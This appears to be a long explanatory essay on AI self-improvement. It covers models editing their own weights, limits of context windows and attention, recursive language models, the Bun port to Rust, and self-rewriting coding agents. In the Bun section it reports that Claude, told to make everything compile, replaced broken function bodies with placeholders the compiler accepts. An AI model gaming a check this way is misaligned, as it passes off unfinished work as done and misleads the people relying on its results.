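The most useful tool is a paired test. The original and edited models answer the same problems with the same random seeds, and the software counts how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong.

In one session, 80.5 percent of the answers ran out of tokens at a limit of 4,096, but 96 percent of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that it reasoned well and failed to stop. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, found that they differed most in a late layer, and weakened that difference there. The paired tests showed that this made things worse. After several more failures, it moved to layer 8, near the start of the network, and averaged the hidden states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers. Writing $u$ for the direction from one average to the other, scaled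 to length one, its edit was

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

This reduces the part of the matrix $W$'s output that lies along $u$ by 5 percent and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if $u$ is (1, 0), an output of (10, 4) becomes (9.5, 4). On 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

The larger gains came from eight further sessions with an added safeguard. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested it on 256 reserved problems, and the model then chose whether to go ahead. It withdrew in five sessions, three times because none of its edits had worked and twice after the check showed almost no benefit. It submitted an edit in the other three:

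| Session | Edit | Change in the check (points) | Change on unseen problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes memory fade much faster in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Subtracts five times one measured direction in the last layer | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 8 | Makes memory fade a little faster in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The layers whose memory fades are linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. According to the model's own explanation, faster fading helps it get stuck less often during long reasoning.

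The check did not reliably show how much an edit would help. Sessions 1 and 8 got the same result on it, but one session's edit turned out to add 6.6 points, while the other's may have added nothing, since its margin of error includes zero. The check used a shorter token limit, which may explain part of the difference.

### How much did the model improve?

According to the paper, accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions. This is true of the model in use, because each submitted edit replaced the one before. But every session started from the original weights and differed only in its random seed, so an edited model never edited itself again. The three submitted edits were separate attempts that happened to come in ascending order of accuracy, which would occur one time in six by chance. In the reverse order, the same edits would have made the model in use worse twice.

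The 6.6-point gain in accuracy is well outside the margin of error of about 1.6 points, but it is narrow: the edited model finished more of its answers, and the finished answers were no more likely to be right. The share of answers that ran out of tokens, at the full limit of 16,384, fell from 33.6 to 26.1 percent. Accuracy divided by the share of answers that finished was about 86 percent both before and after the edit. The edit is useful and adds no computation per answer, but it is closer to correcting a tendency to run too long than to teaching the model new mathematics.

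The researchers also tested these edits only on mathematics problems. Faster fading in 48 layers could plausibly hurt a model that has to remember the start of a long document, and the experiment wouldn't have detected that.

Graded answers had a more limited part in this than one might expect. The direction in layer 8 came from comparing finished answers with unfinished ones, and nobody needs an answer key to tell those apart. The key showed that finished answers were nearly always right, so that stopping was the thing to fix. It also exposed the many edits that did harm. Without it, the model could have found an edit that made it stop early with a wrong answer and counted that as a success. (Whether an answer key is outside input is a question for a later section.)

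### The repair experiment

A model may fail to improve itself because it is bad at editing its weights, or because they contain nothing that a simple edit can fix. To find out which, the researchers damaged a copy of the 27-billion-weight model in a known place. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with very strong noise, and the copy then solved none of 200 test problems. They had the intact model try to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupt.

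The model first edited the early layers, but those edits failed. It then compared the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no higher than about 162 in any other. The model capped every weight beyond 15 times the typical size in the damaged matrix and in 19 others that didn't need it. The copy then solved 33 percent of the problems, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55 percent.

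The repair also worked on images, which the session had not used. Across six image benchmarks, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3 to 70.2 percent. The undamaged model scored 84.3 percent. So the edit had fixed a general fault rather than just fitting the practice problems.

The fault was easy to find, however. Noise less than a third as strong barely affected the model, so the researchers had to use noise so extreme that a simple search for outliers would reveal it. The cap made the random values small enough to do little harm, but it didn't recover the lost ones. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* compares the model to a physician who falls ill and treats themself, but in the experiment a healthy model repaired a damaged copy of itself.

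### Why the smaller models failed

The researchers gave the same task to models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. All of them had the same visible problem, answers cut off by the token limit, and none improved.

Nine out of ten pieces of code the smallest model wrote failed to run. It never tested itself, and once described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model could use the tools, but it guessed at edits without looking at its hidden states. In all 17 of its paired tests, the edited version solved nothing, while the original solved 40 to 50 percent. The model kept adding edits until it had changed 240 sets of weights, and undid them only at the end.

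The 9-billion-weight model mostly added random noise. It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests couldn't detect a drop in accuracy, and it submitted an edit that took its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. In its repair session, its code printed a figure for the damaged matrix about eight times higher than for any other matrix, but the model didn't comment on it.

These failures have less to do with knowledge of neural networks than with running an experiment: measuring before acting, choosing a test that could show harm, and stopping when the results are bad. The paper reaches a similar conclusion. It also says that the ability "emerges with scale", but one model family and a single session per task for each of the smaller models are limited evidence for that. The largest model also undid its edit to its own weights when it had the same token limit as the others.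 It succeeded after a lower limit reduced the compute its tests needed.

### Does a self-improver need a description of itself?

Some researchers think such access is essential. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that a system can sustain its own improvement only if it can obtain and use an adequate description of itself. They start from John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines in the 1940s. Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves. His design for a machine above that level had working parts and a tape that described them.

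The mathematics comes from Kleene's second recursion theorem. Take any computable rule $f$ that turns every program into some program. The theorem states that there is a program $e$ that behaves exactly like $f(e)$:

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

where $\varphi_e$ is whatever $e$ computes. The proof is short. For any program $x$, let $s(x)$ be a program that runs $x$ on its own code, treats the output as another program, and runs that. Let $d$ be a program that takes $x$ and computes $f(s(x))$, and let $e = s(d)$. Running $e$ means running $d$ on its own code, which gives $f(s(d))$, and then running the result. But $f(s(d))$ is $f(e)$, so $e$ does what $f(e)$ does.

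If $f$ turns $x$ into a program that prints $x$, then $e$ prints its own code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang choose a rule that simulates $x$ for a limited number of steps, scores the result and produces a modified version of $x$. The theorem then guarantees a program that simulates, scores and modifies itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang limit the steps because some programs run forever, and the theorem applies only to rules that always finish.

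The theorem proves that such programs exist, but it doesn't show that any particular language model is one or that the modifications improve the program. The same paper proves that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues describe the claim that sustained self-improvement requires this design as a conjecture. They also say that their view of current models, which they credit only with "quasi-introspection", is an architectural assessment that doesn't follow from the theorem alone. They base this assessment on a lack of evidence that models have complete access to themselves, and on possible bottlenecks such as the limited computation behind each token.

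I̵t is possible to doubt the conjecture using von Neumann's own machines.

Zhang and colleagues explain that random changes to the tape can produce better machines over many generations, if the better ones survive and copy themselves. Those machines need a description to copy, but they don't need to simulate or understand it, because selection preserves the changes that help. Zhang and colleagues could reply that they are interested in directed changes, not random ones. That would leave open whether random changes with good tests could take AI systems just as far, if more slowly.

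The self-rewriting experiment meets much of Zhang and colleagues' requirement. The model could look up nearly any of its weights, run itself, compare its behaviour before and after a change, and keep the change. It never saw all its weights at once, since they take up about 54 gigabytes and each piece of code could return only 10,000 characters. But Zhang and colleagues allow for a description that isn't a literal copy of every weight, and a program that can look up its weights in a file arguably has such a description.

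It falls short in two ways. First, the model couldn't change several parts of the system, including the input and output layers and the software that ran the sessions and tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues want a system that can also modify the process by which it modifies itself. Second, the model had access to its weights but little understanding of them. Most of the edits it tried in the layer 8 session did harm, and it found the good one by trial and error. This lack of understanding may not matter much for self-improvement if testing takes little time and compute and the tests are good.

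### Updates that accumulate

None of these papers shows a model at the scale of the leading commercial systems keeping its older abilities through a long series of updates. SEAL's eight updates are the longest series in which researchers checked for forgetting after every step, and they found it. The largest model, with 120 billion weights, went through 50 steps, but these only had to preserve progress on one problem.

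A serious loss can also go unnoticed in a short series of updates. If each update destroyed 0.1 percent of a model's remaining older abilities, the loss after eight updates would be 0.8 percent, roughly the size of the random error in the 490-problem test. After a year of daily updates, it would be about 31 percent.

A developer can guard against this by keeping every version of the model and restoring an earlier one when a test score drops. Edits like those in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* are easy to undo because each one is a short piece of code. But this protects only the abilities somebody tests, and a general-purpose model has far more abilities than any test suite covers. A natural next experiment would be to start a ninth session from the weights session 8 produced, continue for a hundred sessions, and test the model on something other than mathematics along the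 way.

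## How much does a finite context window limit a model?

Frozen weights would hardly matter if a context window could hold everything an agent had ever read and done. Windows have grown quickly, from about 4,000 tokens in the first version of ChatGPT to hundreds of thousands or millions by the mid-2020s. But long contexts take a lot of compute, and models use some parts of them better than others.

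### What a long context costs

For each token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against the key of every token so far, turns the scores into percentages, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. A text of $n$ tokens therefore needs $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons, which is 500,500 for a thousand tokens and 2,001,000 for two thousand. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and a large model repeats them in thousands of heads.

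The parts of the network other than attention handle each token separately, so their arithmetic only doubles when the text doubles in length. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for example, is an open model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads of width 128. By a rough count, attention accounts for under 1 percent of its arithmetic on a text of a thousand tokens. Attention equals everything else combined at about 107,000 tokens, and at a million it takes more than nine times as much.

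Memory can run out sooner. The software keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. The size of this cache in bytes is

$$M = 2 \times L \times H \times d \times b \times n$$

where the 2 stands for keys and values, $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads, $d$ their width and $b$ the bytes per number. Llama's 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. With 2 bytes a number, each token needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens need 328 GB, more than twice the space of the weights themselves. If the heads didn't share, the figure would be 2.6 TB.

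The processors have to read this whole cache to produce each new token. Batching helps little, because each conversation has its own cache.

### Cheaper kinds of attention

Engineers have several ways of cutting these costs. For a million tokens and a model of Llama's shape, the figures come out roughly like this:

| Method | Comparisons per head | Stored context |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 500 billion | 328 GB |
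| Full attention, cache stored at 4 bits a number | 500 billion | 82 GB |
| Each token sees only the last 4,096 | 4 billion | 1.3 GB |
| Each token sees 4,096 chosen from anywhere | 4 billion, plus the choosing | 328 GB |
| Linear attention | none between pairs | 0.02 GB |

Storing the cache at lower precision makes the keys and values slightly less accurate but doesn't change the number of comparisons. Other compression methods delete entries that seem unimportant, which is riskier because a later question may depend on them.

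The two middle rows of the table after that are forms of sparse attention. With a sliding window, information from further back can reach a token only by passing through intermediate tokens, layer by layer. Choosing tokens from anywhere in the context lets the model attend to distant text directly, but the full cache has to stay in memory because any token could matter later. The selection also has to be accurate and take little compute. If the selection misses the one clause in a contract that matters, the model will answer as if the clause weren't there.

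Linear attention changes the scoring. Ordinary attention weights each value by $e^{q \cdot k}$, so the software can't combine the keys until it knows the query. If the weight is simply $q \cdot k$, it can:

$$\sum_j v_j\,(k_j \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\,q$$

The matrix in brackets has a fixed size, and the software can discard each token's key and value after adding the token to it. This is the same kind of sum as the weight change in von Oswald's comparison of in-context learning with a training step. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that linear time is possible whenever the score is a polynomial. With eight 128 × 128 matrices in each of 80 layers, the memory totals 21 MB, as much as the ordinary cache uses for 64 tokens.

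A fixed-size memory cannot always recall values exactly. For example, if the keys have width 2 and the matrix stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under (0, 1), the matrix is (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. Adding the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8) changes the matrix to (11, 15), and the same query then returns 11. Better update rules reduce this interference, but the memory's capacity is still limited. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry 16.6 bits, so no encoding could fit more than about 10 million arbitrary tokens into 21 MB.

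Designers can combine linear-attention layers with a few full-attention layers that provide the recall. The 27-billion-weight model that edited its own weights uses linear attention in at least 48 of its layers. If 60 of Llama's 80 layers were linear, the cache for a million tokens would shrink to about 82 GB. The cache would still grow with every token, but at a quarter of the rate.

### How much of the window a model uses

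The advertised context window is an upper limit. The effective context length, over which a model still uses the text reliably, is often much shorter. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that Llama 3.1 70B, trained for 128,000 tokens, effectively used only about 64,000. The paper also reports that most open models effectively use well under half of their training length.

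Many tests check whether models can find a passage by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking for it back. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that models can do worse on long inputs even when they can find the right passage. They took short problems that models could already solve, put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays by the programmer Paul Graham. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure.

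The small model Llama 3.1 8B perfectly recited 970 out of 1,000 general-knowledge questions stretched to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2 percent. In an even simpler task, the model received the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. Its accuracy started at 96 percent and had dropped by 59 percent at about 7,000 tokens, a small fraction of its context window, while its recitation score dropped by only 8 percent.

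The essays could have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, and performance still fell. They then masked the filler so the model could attend only to the facts and the question. Only the distance between the facts and the question now differed from the short version, and performance still fell. But it also fell when they moved the facts to just before the question. There are probably at least two causes, since distance can't be the only one.

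The larger commercial models did better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic and 1 on general knowledge, and still added up the variables perfectly. Gemini's arithmetic score rose by 6.2 points. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on general knowledge but only 6 on arithmetic. This loss seems too uneven to be a general effect of length, and may have had more to do with the format of its answers. The published results for Claude also probably contain a copying error, since its figures for adding variables and for coding are identical.

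These models all date from around 2024, so the sizes of the losses are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do. The design of the experiment is still useful, because near-perfect retrieval over a million tokens does not show that a model can reason over them.

A simple partial fix is to have the model recite the relevant facts, then have the software put them in a new, short prompt with the question. This raised GPT-4o's score on RULER, a long-context benchmark, by up to 4 percent. The fix depends on the model identifying the relevant facts, which is easy when they sit in one block and much harder when they are scattered across a year of project files.

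### What a fixed window can compute

Suppose a model had no trouble using its window. Would the window's size still limit what the model could work out?

A finite context window does limit a model in one sense. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token is deterministic, so the text in its window completely determines what it does next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible full windows. Because that number is finite, such a model is equivalent to a finite automaton, the weakest of the standard models of computation, as Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. A finite automaton can't compare two texts of unlimited length, for example, because it eventually runs out of states for remembering the first one. If the model keeps writing while old text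 drops out of the window, it must eventually start repeating the same text in an endless loop.

A laptop with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton, yet laptops compute well. The difference is that people can expand a laptop's storage by plugging in another disk.

Schuurmans did the equivalent for Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights. Without changing the weights, he connected the model to an external memory that it could read from and write to, and used a fixed set of prompts as the program. The combination exactly simulated a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any algorithm if it has enough tape. At each step, such a machine reads one symbol, then follows its rules to write a symbol and move along the tape. The one he chose has 15 internal states and 2 symbols, so the model has to handle at most 30 combinations of state and symbol,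 few enough for a person to check them all.

Software can bring any information outside the context window back in for a later pass, which answers part of Kimuya and colleagues' claim that such information is inaccessible.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later proved that an unaided language model, without a separate memory, can simulate a universal Turing machine if its chain of thought can grow without limit. The model's output works as the tape, arranged as a queue. The model reads from the front and appends new text at the end, so it never needs the whole queue in its context window. This is slow because the model has to work through everything ahead of a symbol to reach it.

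These theorems assume a good deal:

- **Storage without limit.** With any fixed amount of storage, the combined system is a finite automaton again, only a larger one.
- **Exact, repeatable steps.** The model has to give the same right output every time it meets the same situation. Sampling at random breaks this, and so can small rounding differences between one run and another.
- **No errors, ever.** If a model gets one step in 10,000 wrong at random, it has a 37 percent chance of completing 10,000 steps correctly and practically no chance of completing a million.

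Error correction could help with the last of these. If three models vote on each step and their errors are independent, the error rate per step falls to about 3 in 100 million, and a million steps succeed 97 percent of the time. But three copies of the same frozen model, given the same input and no randomness, will make the same mistakes. The voters need to differ in some way, for example by including another model or a program that checks the step.

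Universality also doesn't require intelligence. In Schuurmans's construction, a table with 30 entries could replace the language model. So the results remove one supposed barrier, but they don't show whether a model will write down the right things or find them again when it needs them. In practice, agents work past a single window with notes, files and compaction, which have their own problems.

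### Is there a fundamentally faster way to compute attention?

Until recently, computer scientists had what looked like good evidence that attention can't be approximated in much less than quadratic time. The strongest version came in September 2026, when Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* that if a well-known conjecture holds, no algorithm can approximate attention, even roughly, on every input in time proportional to $n^{2-q}$ for any fixed $q > 0$. A month later, AI systems refuted the conjecture.

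The conjecture was the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which concerns a problem called $k$-SAT. The task in $k$-SAT is to set $n$ true-or-false variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most $k$ variables. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps. Under SETH, no algorithm can do substantially better, meaning that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is some $k$ for which $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps are not enough.

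Getting from SETH to attention takes two steps. EPFL's lecture notes *Fine-Grained and Parameterized Complexity* (2021) give the classic version of the first. If 40 variables are split into two groups of 20, each group has $2^{20}$ possible settings, about a million. Each setting becomes a row with a 0 for every condition it satisfies and a 1 for every other condition. Two settings, one from each group, solve the problem if, for every condition, at least one of their rows has a 0, which makes the rows orthogonal. Checking all pairs takes $2^{40}$ comparisons. A method that found an orthogonal pair among $N$ rows in $N^{1.5}$ steps would need only $2^{30}$, and in general it would disprove SETH.

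The second step recasts a search for close pairs as an attention computation. Haverbeck and colleagues use a related problem, finding two rows, one from each of two lists, that are nearly as close together as the closest such pair. They turn one list into queries and the other into keys, so that close pairs score high, and add dummy keys whose scores fall between those of close and distant pairs. The real keys carry the value 1 and the dummies carry 0, so the attention output is near 1 if a query has a close partner and near 0 if it doesn't. An approximation with any error below 0.5 can distinguish the two cases. A fast attention algorithm would therefore find close pairs fast, which is impossible if SETH is true.

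This extends to the shortcuts that engineers use. Under SETH, even allowing any polynomial-time preprocessing of the cache can't guarantee that each new token takes much less time than a full scan. Nor can a sparse method always find the important tokens quickly, even when a single token receives nearly all the attention.

Then OpenAI proved that the ordinary exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false, and Anthropic released its own proof. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves $k$-SAT in roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps for every fixed $k$. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later.

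This doesn't make attention faster. As Fortnow notes, the consequences derived from these hypotheses could still be true. The proofs show that a fast algorithm for attention would give a fast one for $k$-SAT, but a fast algorithm for $k$-SAT doesn't give one for attention. According to the EPFL notes, which predate this result, SETH could fail while finding orthogonal pairs of vectors stayed hard, so they recommend putting more trust in bounds based on the second assumption. Some of the attention results could survive in that form, since *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) derives its bounds from the hardness of orthogonal vectors and a related problem. But they now need a new premise, and confidence in such premises has fallen. In the same month, Anthropic found faster algorithms for two other problems that researchers had long assumed were hard,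 as Bill Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

One of these, 3SUM, is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The new algorithm takes $n^{1.9992}$ steps instead of $n^2$. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, that saves about 1 percent of the steps. A similar speedup for attention would be a major theorem but would have no practical effect on electricity costs.

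The bounds concern only the amount of computation required. Reading ten million tokens with a model of Llama's shape takes about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A chip that does $10^{15}$ operations a second would need 37 hours, and a hundred of them working perfectly in parallel would need about 22 minutes. That is expensive for one prompt, but possible. The bounds also cover only the worst case, over inputs designed to be difficult. Haverbeck and colleagues say explicitly that they don't rule out methods that work well on ordinary text, which are the methods companies use.

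### Is context loss a mathematical necessity?

Mohsin and colleagues make the stronger claim that models inevitably use less context than their windows allow, which they call "not architectural accident but mathematical necessity". They give three reasons, each with a proof.

Training contains few examples of tokens that are far apart. In a large collection of web text cut to 2,048 tokens, fewer than 20 percent of token pairs lay more than half a window apart. Much of this shortage would remain with better-chosen data, because even if every document filled the window exactly, only 25 percent of the pairs would be that far apart. A developer can give a model more practice at long distances by training it on texts longer than it will need to handle.

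The accompanying proof has a gap. It splits the training update into a part that passes through one distant pair of tokens and a part that doesn't. It shows that the first part is small when such pairs are rare, but then applies that limit to the whole update. A transformer uses the same weights to compute queries and keys at every position, so training on nearby tokens also changes how the model handles distant ones. Even if the limit held, it would grow with the number of training steps, so more training would loosen it.

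Their second reason is that the signal marking a token's position fades with distance. Transformers often encode position with waves of different frequencies, and for tokens far apart these waves tend to cancel out. The proof assumes evenly spaced frequencies, but the original transformer used geometrically spaced ones, and its slowest wave repeats only after about 63,000 tokens. Developers can stretch the waves by changing one constant, which Mohsin and colleagues list as a remedy. They also grant that a token's content can make up for a weak position signal.

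The argument about crowding is the best of the three. Attention percentages add up to 100, so every extra token competes for a share. If one relevant token has score $s$ and the other $N-1$ all score 0, the relevant one gets

$$P = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + (N-1)}$$

With $s = 10$, the share is 96 percent among a thousand tokens and 2 percent among a million. For any fixed score, the share approaches zero as the text grows. This is a property of the standard attention formula, which more data does not change.

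The score has to rise only with the logarithm of the length, though, so the problem is less severe than it sounds. Going from a thousand tokens to a million takes 6.9 extra points, and doubling the text takes 0.7. Mohsin and colleagues call this a steep requirement, but a head of width 128, with the usual scaling, can reach a score of 13.8 when the query and key line up and their entries are only about 1.1 in size. It is harder to keep a million irrelevant tokens from scoring high by accident, and that depends on training. Sparse attention avoids most of the competition by including only a few thousand tokens.

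The same logarithm also matters for how much compute attention needs. Haverbeck and colleagues point out that fast and highly accurate approximations exist when the entries of the queries and keys grow more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$. Entries that small can't produce a score gap of $\log n$, so a head restricted to them can't single out one token in a long text. To do that, it needs larger entries, which the guarantee of a fast, accurate approximation doesn't cover.

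Some of the failures that Mohsin and colleagues cite don't seem to come from context length. In one test, models have to trace family relationships through scattered facts, and they already struggle at 2,000 tokens. None of the three mechanisms should matter much at that length, so this looks like a weakness in reasoning.

The remaining limit applies to one kind of attention and grows slowly, and the paper lists more than one remedy for it. Comparing the usable context with the advertised window also makes the shortfall look worse than it is. Llama 3.1 could use 64,000 tokens effectively, which is half of what Meta advertised but about sixteen times the entire window of the first ChatGPT.

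## Can notes, files and better tools make up for frozen weights and finite context?

Schuurmans supplied his model's program himself, but an agent on a real job has to manage its own memory.

### Getting past a single window

Suppose the assistant that fixed the February bug gets a job lasting a week. Its commands, error messages and failed attempts soon outgrow the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces a long working history with a shorter summary. But each summary can drop details, and the losses add up. If a detail has a 90 percent chance of surviving each summary, it has only about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. The model also writes each summary before it is clear which details will matter, so it may leave out an odd warning from Monday that would have explained Thursday's crash.

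An agent can save a plan, a list of decisions or a working script to a file and load it unchanged days later. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an overview of the research, contrasts two designs. AutoGPT, an agent from 2023, put everything into its own context, and within an hour it was rereading old plans and redoing finished work. In Geoffrey Huntley's "ralph loop", every round starts in an empty session, and two files carry the plan and the lessons forward.

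When an agent has enough files, the hard part is finding the right one. It can search by keyword or by meaning, but it won't search for a note it has no reason to think exists. It can also give part of the job to another model call and get back only the result, so that the reading for that part doesn't fill its own context window.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes all these methods with one function, which takes the full record of the work and returns the part that the model sees next. Compaction, retrieval and delegation are different choices of that function. Most harnesses fix the choice in advance, but a model can also choose while it works.

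### Recursive language models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, had models do this by writing programs:

1. The software stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session. The main model sees only a short description of it, such as its length and opening words.
2. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it up, or passes pieces of it to other model calls. The code can make these calls inside a loop.
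3. The software runs the code and keeps the results as variables. It adds only a short excerpt of any printed output to the model's context.
4. This repeats until the code puts a final answer in a particular variable.

The context window now limits the number of turns rather than the length of the text. At 2,000 tokens per turn, GPT-5's 272,000-token window holds 136 turns, and each turn can launch thousands of calls.

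In the main tests, GPT-5 wrote the programs and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the calls. The scores below are percentages:

| Method | Questions about code (up to 4.2 million tokens) | Research questions (6–11 million) | Totals over a list (131,000) | Pairs in a list (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
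| Recursive, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the research questions, most of the benefit came from moving the text out of the window, since an ordinary coding agent that could search a file did slightly better than the recursive method. The list in the last column fits easily into GPT-5's window, yet the model on its own scored almost nothing, because the questions require it to compare nearly every pair of entries. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, which a program can loop over but a model reading from top to bottom has no practical way to cover.

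The comparison with compaction is somewhat unfair, because Zhang and colleagues saved money by having the much smaller GPT-5-nano write the summaries. They didn't make this substitution in their tests with another model, Qwen3-Coder, and there the recursive method led on the research questions by 44.7 to 38.0 instead of 91.3 to 70.5.

Models also differ in how well they use the method. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and its score on the list totals fell from 48.0 to 32.0 when it could make three levels of calls. On a separate test of long reasoning, the method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 but cut its mathematics score from 26.0 to 5.6. The mathematics score rose to 32.0 when the researchers gave the model hints about how to divide up the problems, so a model can have the tools it needs and still divide a problem badly.

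### Porting Bun

Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) counts 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. At an assumed ten tokens a line, that is about 5.4 million tokens, more than five times the size of a million-token context window. But the average file is about 3,700 tokens, so one file easily fits in the window along with instructions for translating it.

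Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to turn each common Zig pattern into Rust, and Claude saved the result as PORTING.md. Other sessions then worked out how long each piece of data in the program has to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second file. These two files gave every later session the same conventions. After a trial on three source files, Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. For each file, one copy translated the code, two looked for mistakes and a fourth corrected them. A short context was an advantage for the reviewers, who saw the changed code but none of the translator's reasoning, so that they wouldn't adopt its assumptions.

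At first none of the new code worked. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the harness saved to a file and divided among the agents. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outsider's reading of the project's change log, also describes parallel agents working from a shared log of compiler results. Once the program compiled, the agents used the failing tests as a to-do list, which shrank from 972 test files to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the port after 11 days, when every test passed on all six platforms, including about 60,000 tests on Linux.

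The code, the two guides and the error lists therefore recorded the state of the work, so no session needed a memory of what the others had done. The error lists were also more reliable than ordinary notes because the compiler and the tests produced a new list from the current code each time, whereas a note that the parser works may be false after the next change.

These checks still needed human supervision. When Sumner asked for everything to compile, Claude started replacing the contents of broken functions with placeholders, which the compiler accepts. Early on, the agents also disrupted each other's work with version-control commands. Sumner, who held some of the project's memory in his head, noticed both problems by reading the output. He changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

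The agents read about 78 billion tokens, roughly 14,500 times the length of the source, although 72 billion were cached text, which costs less to process again. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, thinks it would have taken three engineers about a year.

A port is close to the ideal case for this method, because the old program defines the right behaviour. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they ran unchanged on the new version. Even so, 19 known regressions got through. In one case, the port had put a necessary step inside a Rust command that checks a condition in test builds. Release builds leave out the command and any code inside it, so that step was missing from the release.

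Few jobs come with a million automatic checks, as this one did. Without those checks, the agents would have needed another way to find out that a file they had marked as finished was wrong.

### Harnesses that rewrite themselves

According to Sumner, Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June, which makes it start about 10 percent faster on Linux. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the version number of this unreleased Bun in his own copy of Claude Code. So Claude had rebuilt part of its own harness, though a person chose the task.

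The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves that choice to the agent. Its name refers to a 2003 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) uses tests instead of proofs. It starts with a simple coding agent, built around a frozen model, and keeps an archive of every working descendant. In each round, the software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The software then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

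After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes were practical and included viewing a file by line, replacing a single passage instead of the whole file, and making several attempts before choosing the best.

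The new harness also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5, the original agent scored 19.0 percent and the evolved one 59.5. The newer model did no better than the old one in the original harness, which was deliberately simple, so that harness was probably limiting both models. On SWE-bench, 80 rounds brought the agent to about the level of the best verified open-source, human-designed agent.

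The paper also reports that when the original agent made all the changes, instead of the improved agents, gains came early and then tapered off quickly. This is evidence of a modest kind of recursion, since agents that were better at coding were also better at improving coding agents.

The 2026 successors mostly changed how the search works:

- The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, as the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains.
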